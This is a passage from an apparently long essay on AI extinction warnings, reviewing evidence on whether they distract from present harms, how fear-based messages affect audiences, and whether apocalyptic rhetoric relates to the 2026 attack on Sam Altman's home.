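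- **More hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation both for the money and for the worry.
- **Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for regulating themselves.** Executives did much the same in the tobacco and energy industries, where they usually played risks down.
- **Companies steer discussion towards the future.** They find little evidence of this. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, for example, the company took the feature offline because present failures also hurt its brand.
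- **Politicians write laws about future AI.** California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems, but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

The paper concludes that the argument that warnings of extinction crowd out other harms is largely unsupported, though it allows that there may be some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for example, might do little to prevent extinction.

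Calling the argument "unsupported" seems fair, but their evidence doesn't show that it is false. They rely mainly on single cases and on alternative explanations that they don't test. The Californian veto shows that one bill failed, but not how much of the legislators' time it had already taken. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

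The claim about investment has since become harder to defend. Big Technology pointed out in September 2026 that politicians were using the latest warnings to call for hearings and pauses, which could slow data centre construction and hurt the AI companies' plans to sell shares. Even if the warnings of 2023 attracted investors, those of 2026 may well put some off.

### What headlines do to readers

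The simplest version of the distraction argument predicts that people who read about extinction will worry less about AI's other harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

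Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened. Not every study included every question. The table gives the effect of reading about existential risk.

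| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
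| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. With that many tests, a few p-values will fall below 0.05 by chance, so they corrected for this.

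The headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of existential harm. They didn't lower people's ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm, and in February they raised them slightly. In June, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

One result fits the distraction argument, but it was probably a fluke. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Losing a job may seem less terrible to someone who has just been thinking about the end of the species. But in the June study, more people took part and each rated all the harms instead of one picked at random. The effect there was slightly positive and could easily have been chance. The May result would still be worth testing again.

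Ratings also let participants express concern about both dangers without choosing between them. A participant can rate extinction and job losses eight out of ten each, but a legislator with one free afternoon can't hold a full hearing on both. In the earlier studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank the outcomes and invited them to sign a petition, which comes closer to forcing a choice, but in their article they judge the distraction argument by the ratings.

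The participants also read five headlines once, shortly before answering, while the coverage of Coxon's resignation went on for weeks. The experiments tested readers rather than editors, who have to drop another story to put extinction on the front page. Readers can't become concerned about a story that nobody prints. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people talk about AI, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

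### What institutions did in 2023

The first big wave of extinction warnings, in spring 2023, gives some idea of how institutions respond to them. Swoboda and colleagues rely on an informal analysis written later that year by someone who works in AI governance and is closer to the people who fear extinction than to their critics. The analysis gathers five kinds of evidence.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI and had herself warned about distraction, called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, elections and workers' rights. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November is better evidence for the critics, because three of its four round tables on risk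 dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that other forums were already handling bias and misinformation. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee sided with the critics, saying that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the warnings. But interest in AI of every kind was rising, so the researchers used a statistical model to try to separate the effect of the warnings from the general trend. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity normally varies) in searches about extinction was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other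 effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which is almost certainly wrong, since a new product could easily drive both.

Prominent critics of AI companies also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave. But some may have become better known because they publicly disagreed with the warnings, in which case their new followers may have been interested in the dispute rather than in their work on bias.

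Funding figures are more informative. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. That November, ten foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million on present harms. But foundations take months to decide on grants, so they may have settled some of the 2023 funding before the warnings.

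On the other side, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has put $336 million into AI safety research focused on alignment. They think such research receives disproportionate resources, and they may be right. But this funding took money away from work on present harms only if Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded that work, and it might instead have funded something unrelated to AI.

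The fifth kind of evidence is a comparison with environmentalism, where people rarely complain that climate change distracts from overfishing or habitat loss. This may just be because most people who care about overfishing also believe in climate change. They could reasonably complain about the neglect of air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of the world's deaths and gets less attention than climate change. But rich countries had mostly dealt with their worst air pollution before they turned to climate change, so the comparison doesn't clearly favour either side.

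None of this evidence is strong alone, and no one knows what would have happened without the warnings. The Algorithmic Justice League might have raised twice as much money, for example. But in 2023, funding for work on present harms did not collapse, and governments did not stop legislating about them.

Extinction had not come to dominate AI safety research either. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few explicitly discussed extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways of making systems safer. But researchers must have begun many of those papers before the warnings, so a review of later papers could produce different results.

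The wave of September 2026 was much bigger, and its coverage gives the critics more to complain about. On their site Normal Tech, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare it with the reaction to the summer's hacks, in which swarms of AI agents broke into real computer systems. Although the hacks had already happened, they produced "a smattering of headlines", orders of magnitude less attention than Coxon's resignation and his predictions of extinction.

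But Coxon can't have taken attention away from the hacks, because they never had any. Narayanan and Kapoor say the response was weak because hacks are in the news every day and this one did no known harm to ordinary people. Coxon's thread may even have sent readers back to the hacks. The Los Angeles Times column, written because of the panic, goes through the hacks and their causes, and ends with a primary school that American forces bombed after relying on AI to choose targets. The columnist complained about distraction but used the public's interest in extinction to tell readers about present harms.

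Disputes about AI can also crowd out study of the danger itself. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two longtime critics of apocalyptic environmentalism complain that arguments over machine consciousness and corporate conspiracies have overshadowed careful study of how AI could actually cause a catastrophe. People who fear extinction have as much reason as anyone to be concerned about this.

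### The finite pool of worry

Climate researchers have been studying a similar problem for longer. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people can only worry so much, so a new threat reduces their concern about an old one. The Covid pandemic was an unusually harsh test of this hypothesis, because it gave almost everyone a large new worry at about the same time.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents considered it a bigger threat than Covid, even a few months into the pandemic. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of stress among young people, calls the evidence mixed. It cites studies in which climate worry, online discussion of the climate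 and attention to climate news fell during the pandemic, and others in which worry fell during armed conflicts.

Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish concern about AI (how worried people say they are when asked) from salience (whether they rank the issue above others). Someone can similarly stop reading about the climate for a year and still call it a grave threat when a researcher asks. Many people express concern about AI, but in Gallup's polls only about half a percent of Americans name it, or advancing technology generally, as the country's most important problem. If concern is fairly stable while attention shifts, Hoes and Gilardi could be right that extinction warnings don't make readers less concerned about other harms, even if critics are also right that the warnings push those harms off front pages.

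The British result is encouraging for advocates who want to warn about extinction. If a pandemic that shut schools barely changed what people thought about the climate, a month of alarming posts probably won't stop them worrying about losing their jobs. But Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become an "intransigent concern" in Britain, where people have been hearing about it for decades. Views about AI are newer and may shift more easily.

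### A narrow or a broad movement

People who worry about AI also have to decide whether to campaign together. Most AI safety advocates used to work by advising officials and writing policy. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with results including Biden's executive order and Britain's AI Security Institute, but reports that some advocates have now turned to protests and hunger strikes. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes a protest in San Francisco that March. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, mostly white men, and one of their signs read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER". The article argues that AI safety needs a movement roughly like the one in an AI-generated picture of the event, which showed a dense crowd behind a banner about saving jobs.

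Kasirzadeh also favours discussing a broad range of harms. She would still discuss extinction but put measurable safety problems first. Lawmakers could then act on specific failures without first deciding whether superintelligence is possible, and engineers who already know how to make aircraft and medicines safe would see how they could contribute. She fears that if the public hears only about extinction, it will conclude that safeguards matter only in extreme cases.

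Advocates who care only about survival may still have a reason to address present harms, including violations of civil rights. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes that such harms can make a catastrophe more likely by magnifying other existential risks. Loi and colleagues sketch one such path, in which human rights violations weaken democracies, the weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and the world can't respond to a serious threat. It is unclear how strong a reason this is, because nobody has measured how likely each step is to lead to the next, and each added step makes the final outcome less certain.

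Loi and colleagues write for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. They take long-term risks seriously but reject an exclusive focus on artificial general intelligence. They accept that work on long-term risks and work on present harms could in theory inform each other. But they think real dialogue is impossible while one side multiplies even a tiny chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, because no present harm can ever outweigh the result. They also object to ever weighing rights against benefits elsewhere.

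This describes some possible allies much better than others, since an advocate who accepts Hubinger's 10% estimate doesn't need to count future people to rank extinction above biased lending software. She would still put AlgorithmWatch's concerns second, but allies don't have to agree on what matters most. Trade unions and churches have campaigned together without such agreement.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more deeply with those who warn of extinction. They consider these people sincere but wrong, and think they harm AI safety. They agree that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. Before Covid, experts estimated that adequate preparation for a pandemic would cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year, and governments didn't pay it. They also accept that swarms of AI agents might do enormous damage to the internet. But they think AI amplifies weaknesses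 society already has, and object when people treat, say, AI-assisted bioweapons as a problem to solve by aligning the AI. They argue that if the weakness is in public health, the money should go there, where it would also help against natural diseases.

In their earlier paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures designed to control a superintelligence would make things much worse, for instance by increasing inequality. But if they are mistaken and somebody builds a system that humans can't control, better hospitals would offer little protection. So their argument for a different agenda rests mostly on their forecast about AI, and only partly on how the public reacts to warnings.

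Their pandemic example also weakens the hope that sober warnings will work better than frightening ones. Since 2009, at least eleven high-level panels have recommended better preparation, with good evidence and no mention of superintelligence, and governments ignored most of their advice. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this makes it hard not to sympathise with people who want to warn more loudly.

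The best reply from the specialists is that different problems need different solutions. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about extinction, said he wants one name for stopping AI from killing everyone and another for making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, said that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. Neither was saying that bias doesn't matter. Separate names also make it easier for advocates to stick to the subject they know best.

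Specialists also fear losing control of the message. Some people in the industry told Albergotti that if "AI safety" came to include disputes about diversity and content moderation, American conservatives might dismiss all of it as "woke AI", including the work on bioweapons. A commenter on *the dial of progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that mass movements are hard to direct, which matters if preventing extinction requires something very specific. For example, a large coalition might win a ban on new data centres and then disband while companies kept training dangerous models in the old ones.

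These are good reasons to keep separate names and separate experts, but they don't rule out supporting the same law. Richards and colleagues, who think extinction very unlikely, expect that everyone can agree to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Restricting the open release of models would divide the same people, because some of them want openness to check for bias and limit the power of large companies. Advocates can find out where they agree with possible allies by asking about one measure at a time, without first settling whose danger is worse.

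## How people respond to frightening messages

Advocates who agree on a law still have to decide how frightening to make the case for it. Hans Jonas hoped that fear would move people to act responsibly, while Emily Forlini thought Jacob Coxon's vague warning was more likely to make people anxious than to change anything. Psychologists have run experiments on this question for more than fifty years, mostly with health warnings. They use the term *fear appeal* for a message that describes a threat to its audience to try to change their attitudes or behaviour.

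### Judging the threat, then the remedy

Early experiments gave conflicting results. In many of them, a more frightening message changed people more, but in others it changed them less or pushed them the wrong way. Kim Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, tried to explain both results with a theory she called the extended parallel process model. It works like this:

1. The listener judges the threat, asking how bad it would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If it seems trivial or remote, she stops paying attention, and nothing else in the message matters.
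2. If the threat seems serious, she becomes afraid and judges the remedy. She asks whether it would work and whether she could carry it out. Her answers make up what psychologists call *efficacy*.
3. If efficacy is high, she tries to control the danger by doing what the message recommends.
4. If efficacy is low, she tries to control her fear instead. She may avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that the speaker is manipulating her.

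Suppose two smokers see the same photograph of a diseased lung. One has a friend who quit smoking with nicotine patches, so she buys some. The other has tried to quit four times and failed, so he turns the packet over. Both are frightened, but only the first believes she can quit.

According to the model, a more frightening message helps only while people's confidence in the remedy keeps up with their sense of the threat. Beyond that point, more fear produces more denial. An advocate who responds to denial by describing the danger more vividly could make things worse, because some of the people in denial may already be the most afraid.

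A weakness of the model is that it can explain almost any result after the fact, because we can say people's efficacy was high if they act and low if they don't. To test the model, researchers have to vary the remedy separately from the threat, or at least ask people how much they believe in the remedy.

### What the health experiments found

*Appealing to fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, with more than 27,000 participants in 248 separate groups. The experiments compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a less frightening one or none.

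The frightening messages had a fairly small effect, moving people an average of 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the frightened group scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

Frightening messages worked better if they included an efficacy statement, which tells people that the remedy works or that they can carry it out. They also worked better if they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, instead of something people would have to keep doing. The researchers looked for conditions in which frightening people did harm, but Dolores Albarracín, the senior researcher, says of such messages in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that "there are no identifiable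 circumstances under which they backfire".

This supports only part of Witte's model. As she predicted, frightening messages worked better when they offered a remedy. But her model also suggests that messages without one should drive people into denial, and on average those messages were less effective but did not backfire. This may be because people often supply the remedy themselves. A smoker who sees an advertisement with no advice in it already knows that she could quit. Someone who hears for the first time that AI might kill everybody has no such remedy in mind, so a frightening message might still backfire with her.

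An average can also hide individual cases in which a message backfired. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, made people more likely to believe that vaccines cause autism.

Changing people's attitudes does not guarantee that they will act. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals changed what people thought about vaccination more than what they intended to do. Only one article measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to whether they did.

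Researchers still disagree about whether frightening messages work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites some who think fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases, and others who think they improve attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Among organisations that run health campaigns, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance believes they don't work.

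### A danger that only governments can reduce

Most of the health research concerns dangers that people can reduce by themselves. A smoker who quits lowers her own risk of cancer even if nobody else quits. Somebody who fears superintelligence can't protect herself this way, because giving up chatbots won't help her if a company she has never dealt with loses control of its system.

When she judges the remedy, she therefore has more to consider than the smoker does. She may ask whether limiting the training of the most powerful models would reduce the danger, whether her government would pass and enforce such a limit, whether other countries would do the same, and whether her own letter or vote would make any difference. If any answer is no, she may conclude there is no point in trying.

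A listener can reasonably doubt that writing to her representative will help, because one letter seldom changes a law. A doctor can truthfully tell a smoker that quitting will improve her health, but an advocate can't truthfully tell each listener that her letter will make her safer. The advocate can instead offer evidence of what groups have achieved, and a group to join.

Denial may also be easier with AI than with a personal risk such as smoking. Smokers who persuade themselves that cigarettes are harmless are more likely to die of cancer. A citizen who persuades herself that AI is harmless feels better at once and is in almost no more danger than before, because one person's opinion hardly affects the outcome.

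In the health studies, fear appeals worked best for single actions, such as getting vaccinated. That is encouraging for advocates who want people to sign a petition, which takes a minute. It is less encouraging for campaigns for new laws, which often last for years and so need repeated effort, as exercise does.

The general advice to describe a remedy along with the danger probably applies to AI too, and may matter more for AI than for smoking. The evidence that leaving out the remedy is harmless is much less applicable to AI.

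### Gloomy messages about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison, since nobody can stop it alone. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. Others included information about scientific agreement and writing to a member of a future generation. A control group read a literary passage.

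Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as higher carbon taxes. They also said whether they would share on social media a fact about how eating less meat and dairy cuts emissions. Finally, they could earn real trees for a planting project by doing a dull task: searching through numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page paid for one tree, up to eight.

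The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. But people who had read it seemed to plant fewer trees than the control group. It also appeared to reduce support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was low or moderate.

Vlasceanu and colleagues mention two possible explanations for the reduced tree planting. Gloom may make people feel helpless, so that planting a tree seems pointless to someone who has just read about a ruined planet. Some participants may also have run out of time or patience, because the planting task came last and the interventions that reduced planting were the ones that took longest. When the researchers adjusted for the time each intervention took, some of the negative effects remained, but five other interventions, not including the gloomy message, now seemed to increase planting.

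The fall in policy support among doubters may be more important for AI. It affected few people in this study, because participants' average belief in climate change was about 86 out of 100. Warnings about extinction by AI reach many more doubters, so a similar effect could do more damage to a campaign. However, the researchers hadn't asked participants what they believed beforehand and had to estimate it. People who doubt a forecast about AI also may not react like people who doubt climate science.

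Writing the letter raised policy support the most, though only by 2.6 points out of 100. Campaigners who judged messages by how widely people shared them would have picked the gloomy one instead. Similarly, Coxon's thread got more than 150 million views, so it spread widely, as the climate study would lead us to expect of a gloomy message. But view counts don't measure whether it led anybody to do anything difficult.

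Experts couldn't have told the campaigners which message would get people to act. In a linked study, academics and members of the public tried to predict the interventions' effects on American participants. The academics were better than the public at predicting changes in belief and policy support, but neither group predicted the effect on tree planting accurately when compared with simple rules such as "nothing will work". Advocates should probably not be certain that fear paralyses people, or that only fear will move them to act.

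### Fear and hope about AI

For her master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger tested frightening and hopeful messages about existential risk from AI. Unlike the materials in experiments that compare extinction with other topics, her articles all covered the same danger and were meant to differ only in emotional tone.

She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. One article focused only on the risks, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one began with fear and moved on to hope.

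The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low risk) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of those who read the frightening article chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to choose 1. But readers found the frightening article less credible, which seems to have limited its effect.

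The result was different for regulation. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and all three articles increased support for this. The hopeful one had the highest average, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be chance. People were more likely to support regulation if they felt more fear or thought regulation would work. The hopeful article was less frightening, but it seems to have made up for this by being more believable and by persuading readers that regulation would be effective. This roughly fits Witte's model, in which readers need to believe in the remedy as well as the threat.

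The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. Readers who felt more hopeful were less likely to want a pause. This may be reasonable, since someone who has just read that researchers are making good progress on safety has less reason to think those researchers need everyone else to stop.

Both the frightening and the hopeful articles made people slightly more likely to say they would look for more information or talk to somebody about AI risk. Advocates who want people to discuss the issue could therefore use either approach, but those seeking a pause would apparently do better with fear.

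These results need repeating before anyone relies on them. Roniger says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the right statistical analyses. She wrote the articles herself, one for each tone, so the hopeful article may have done well because of an argument or a phrase that had nothing to do with hope. She tried to deal with this by asking readers what they had felt, but she couldn't assign feelings at random. People who already worried about AI may have been quicker to feel afraid and more likely to support a pause.

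An advocate can also make a danger feel more real without making it sound larger. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about harm from AI. Every story increased their concern, but stories about particular victims raised it more than stories that used statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. This is harder to do honestly with extinction, because any individual victim has to be imaginary, while a reporter can interview someone who lost her savings to AI-enabled fraud.

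None of these experiments shows whether the frightened readers' beliefs became more accurate. If a campaign measures only whether concern increased, it will count readers who now overestimate the danger as successes.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised common objections, and then took questions from the audience. Attendees could answer a short survey on their phones before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results.

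For the main question, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from about 50% to about 70% if we use the middle of each. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 went up, and 6 went down. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The mean gives a better idea of how much the audience changed, because the median can jump by 20 points when a few people near the middle move up one range.

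Newcomers to the subject moved most:

| How much they had already heard | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing at all. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it may mean nothing. Attendees also decided for themselves whether they were experts.

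People also became more confident in their answers, by 0.3 points overall on a five-point scale and by 0.8 among those who had heard only a little. Kestin and Soares think this suggests that attendees gained clarity. It may, but an hour with a persuasive speaker can also make newcomers overconfident.

The audience was very unusual. Before Soares spoke, its median answer was already about 50%, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. AI researchers were asked nearly the same question in a 2023 survey, though without the assumption that companies would be unimpeded, and their median answer was 5%. People who give up an evening to hear about a book with that title are likely to be interested in its argument, so we can't assume the talk would have the same effect on people who wouldn't have come.

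Only half of the audience appears in the matched results. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and 24 answered only the second. If some of those 40 were unimpressed and left early or didn't bother with the second survey, the results would make the talk look more persuasive than it was.

There was also no control group. Something about the evening probably did change people's minds, because few would revise such an estimate during an hour spent on something else. But without a comparison, we can't tell how much the arguments, the speaker's manner and attendees' sense of the answer he wanted each contributed. A critic of Soares might have moved the same audience just as far in the other direction. The organisers could have tested this by randomly assigning people to hear one speaker or the other. Soares was also one of the two people who reported the results. He and Kestin openly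 discuss the self-selection and possible social pressure, but results from an outside team would have been more convincing.

The survey had no question about whether attendees felt afraid, and nobody checked what they believed or did a month later. It shows that a serious talk about extinction needn't drive a sympathetic audience into denial, but an unsympathetic audience might respond differently.

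### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Surveys of this size can't detect reactions that occur in one listener in a million. On 10 April 2026, at about 4 a.m., somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It briefly set fire to a security gate but injured nobody. Less than an hour later, according to the authorities, a 20-year-old man from Texas went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested him there. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, and also faces federal charges.

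Prosecutors say the man charged in the attack on Sam Altman's home was carrying a document that warned of "our impending extinction" and named AI executives. According to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), he had written that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s San Francisco* reports that the federal complaint points to his opposition to AI as the main motive.

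In AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026), his lawyer instead attributes what he did to a mental health crisis, not a desire to hurt anyone, and says he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI. His parents also said he had recently begun to have mental health problems. At a hearing in July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026).

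Both explanations can be true. Someone who is losing touch with reality may form delusions about whatever already frightens him. If he had been reading about something else, he might have attacked somebody else or nobody, but no one can check this.

It is also unclear which messages influenced him. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, said he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group said one had been flagged as "ambiguous". Altman suggested that a critical profile of him in *The New Yorker*, published that week, may have played a part, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026). Shortly after the arrest, FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home charged*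 reported that nobody knew what had triggered the turn to violence.

Police have also considered whether he had help. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that they were trying to identify a young woman who phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

There is good evidence that the man accused of the attack feared extinction by AI, and some evidence that he was seriously ill. There is no public evidence that any particular warning caused the attack. A trial might establish whether he was responsible for his actions, but probably not whether a calmer public debate would have prevented the attack.

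### Does apocalyptic language lead to violence?

Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that apocalyptic rhetoric makes violence more likely. People who believe the end is near will accept more risk to prevent it, and may decide that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. The Islamic State used an apocalyptic vision to recruit followers and justify its brutality. Abrams also cites Ted Kaczynski, who sent bombs for nearly twenty years because he thought modern technology was a disaster for humanity. Another example is the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to believe that AI would threaten humanity.

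Before the attack on Altman's home, the suspect told the makers of a podcast that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". Abrams says this mindset led him to attack. But the interview shows only that he held the belief beforehand, and many people who hold it have never hurt anyone.

Abrams's own figures show that the connection between apocalyptic belief and violence is weak for most people. A 2022 poll found that nearly 40% of Americans thought they were living in the end times, which would be roughly 100 million adults. Almost none of them attack anybody, so the belief alone is not enough to make a person violent.

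Warnings about AI may be more likely to provoke violence than religious predictions of the end of the world, because they blame particular companies, whose leaders can be identified and attacked. Even a tiny effect could matter. If a warning reaches 100 million people and makes one in 50 million of them violent, there will be two attackers, yet no experiment could detect the effect. It is therefore plausible that apocalyptic language adds to the risk, but we can't tell from a handful of cases how much it adds, if anything. To find out, researchers would need to compare people who heard such language with similar people who didn't, which would be hard because violence is so rare.

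Advocates can reply that stating a sincere belief and asking for a law is not incitement. American law makes a similar distinction. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Evan Hubinger's statement that he puts the chance of extinction above 10% doesn't advocate breaking any law. The document that prosecutors describe is different because it allegedly encouraged others to kill. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack, and the institute's Anthony Aguirre said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI".

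This convincingly answers a charge of incitement, but Abrams makes a weaker charge. Speech can be sincere, lawful and peaceful in intent and still make violence slightly more likely. That is true of much speech we wouldn't want to lose. If Altman is right about the magazine profile, reporters who investigate powerful people also run this risk, and few would say they should stop.

Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about the danger but to rely on "facts and not fear". That is hard to do when the speaker believes the facts are frightening. When an interviewer asked the climate campaigner Bill McKibben whether he might scare people into doing nothing, he replied, "Reality is what it is, and we should describe it", according to the Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of Climate Change Activism* (2016). The essay goes further and suggests that scaring people may be good if it leads to positive change.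 McKibben's answer doesn't depend on that claim, which would also excuse exaggeration. An advocate can say that a danger is real without calling it certain, and can criticise a company's decisions without calling its staff murderers.

Advocates can also explain why violence wouldn't work. If someone killed one executive, every other company would keep training its models, and officials would find it easier to treat peaceful campaigners as a threat. Offering a lawful remedy may also help prevent violence, a benefit that Witte's model doesn't cover. If an advocate says that everyone will die, that companies control the politicians and that no law can help, most listeners will probably stop listening, but a few may decide that only unlawful remedies are left. Naming a bill, a public meeting or a group to join at least gives them another option. No one has tested whether this works, but efficacy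 statements also make ordinary listeners more likely to act, so advocates have a reason to include one anyway.

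## What mentioning benefits and objections does

An advocate who names a bill must also decide whether to mention the case against it. The bill might delay new medicines, for example, or some experts might doubt the danger it addresses. Persuasion researchers call a message *one-sided* if it leaves such points out and *two-sided* if it includes them. A two-sided message is *refutational* if it answers the opposing points and *non-refutational* if it only mentions them. A two-sided message can still be unfair, for example if a campaigner raises six objections and answers all of them badly.

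### How long would the war last?

In early 1945 the US Army thought its soldiers were too optimistic about how soon the war would end. The people who made its orientation programmes disagreed about whether to include opposing arguments when most of the evidence supported one conclusion. Some thought including them would only raise doubts. Others thought that men who disagreed would be rehearsing their own arguments anyway, and would resent it if the programme didn't mention them.

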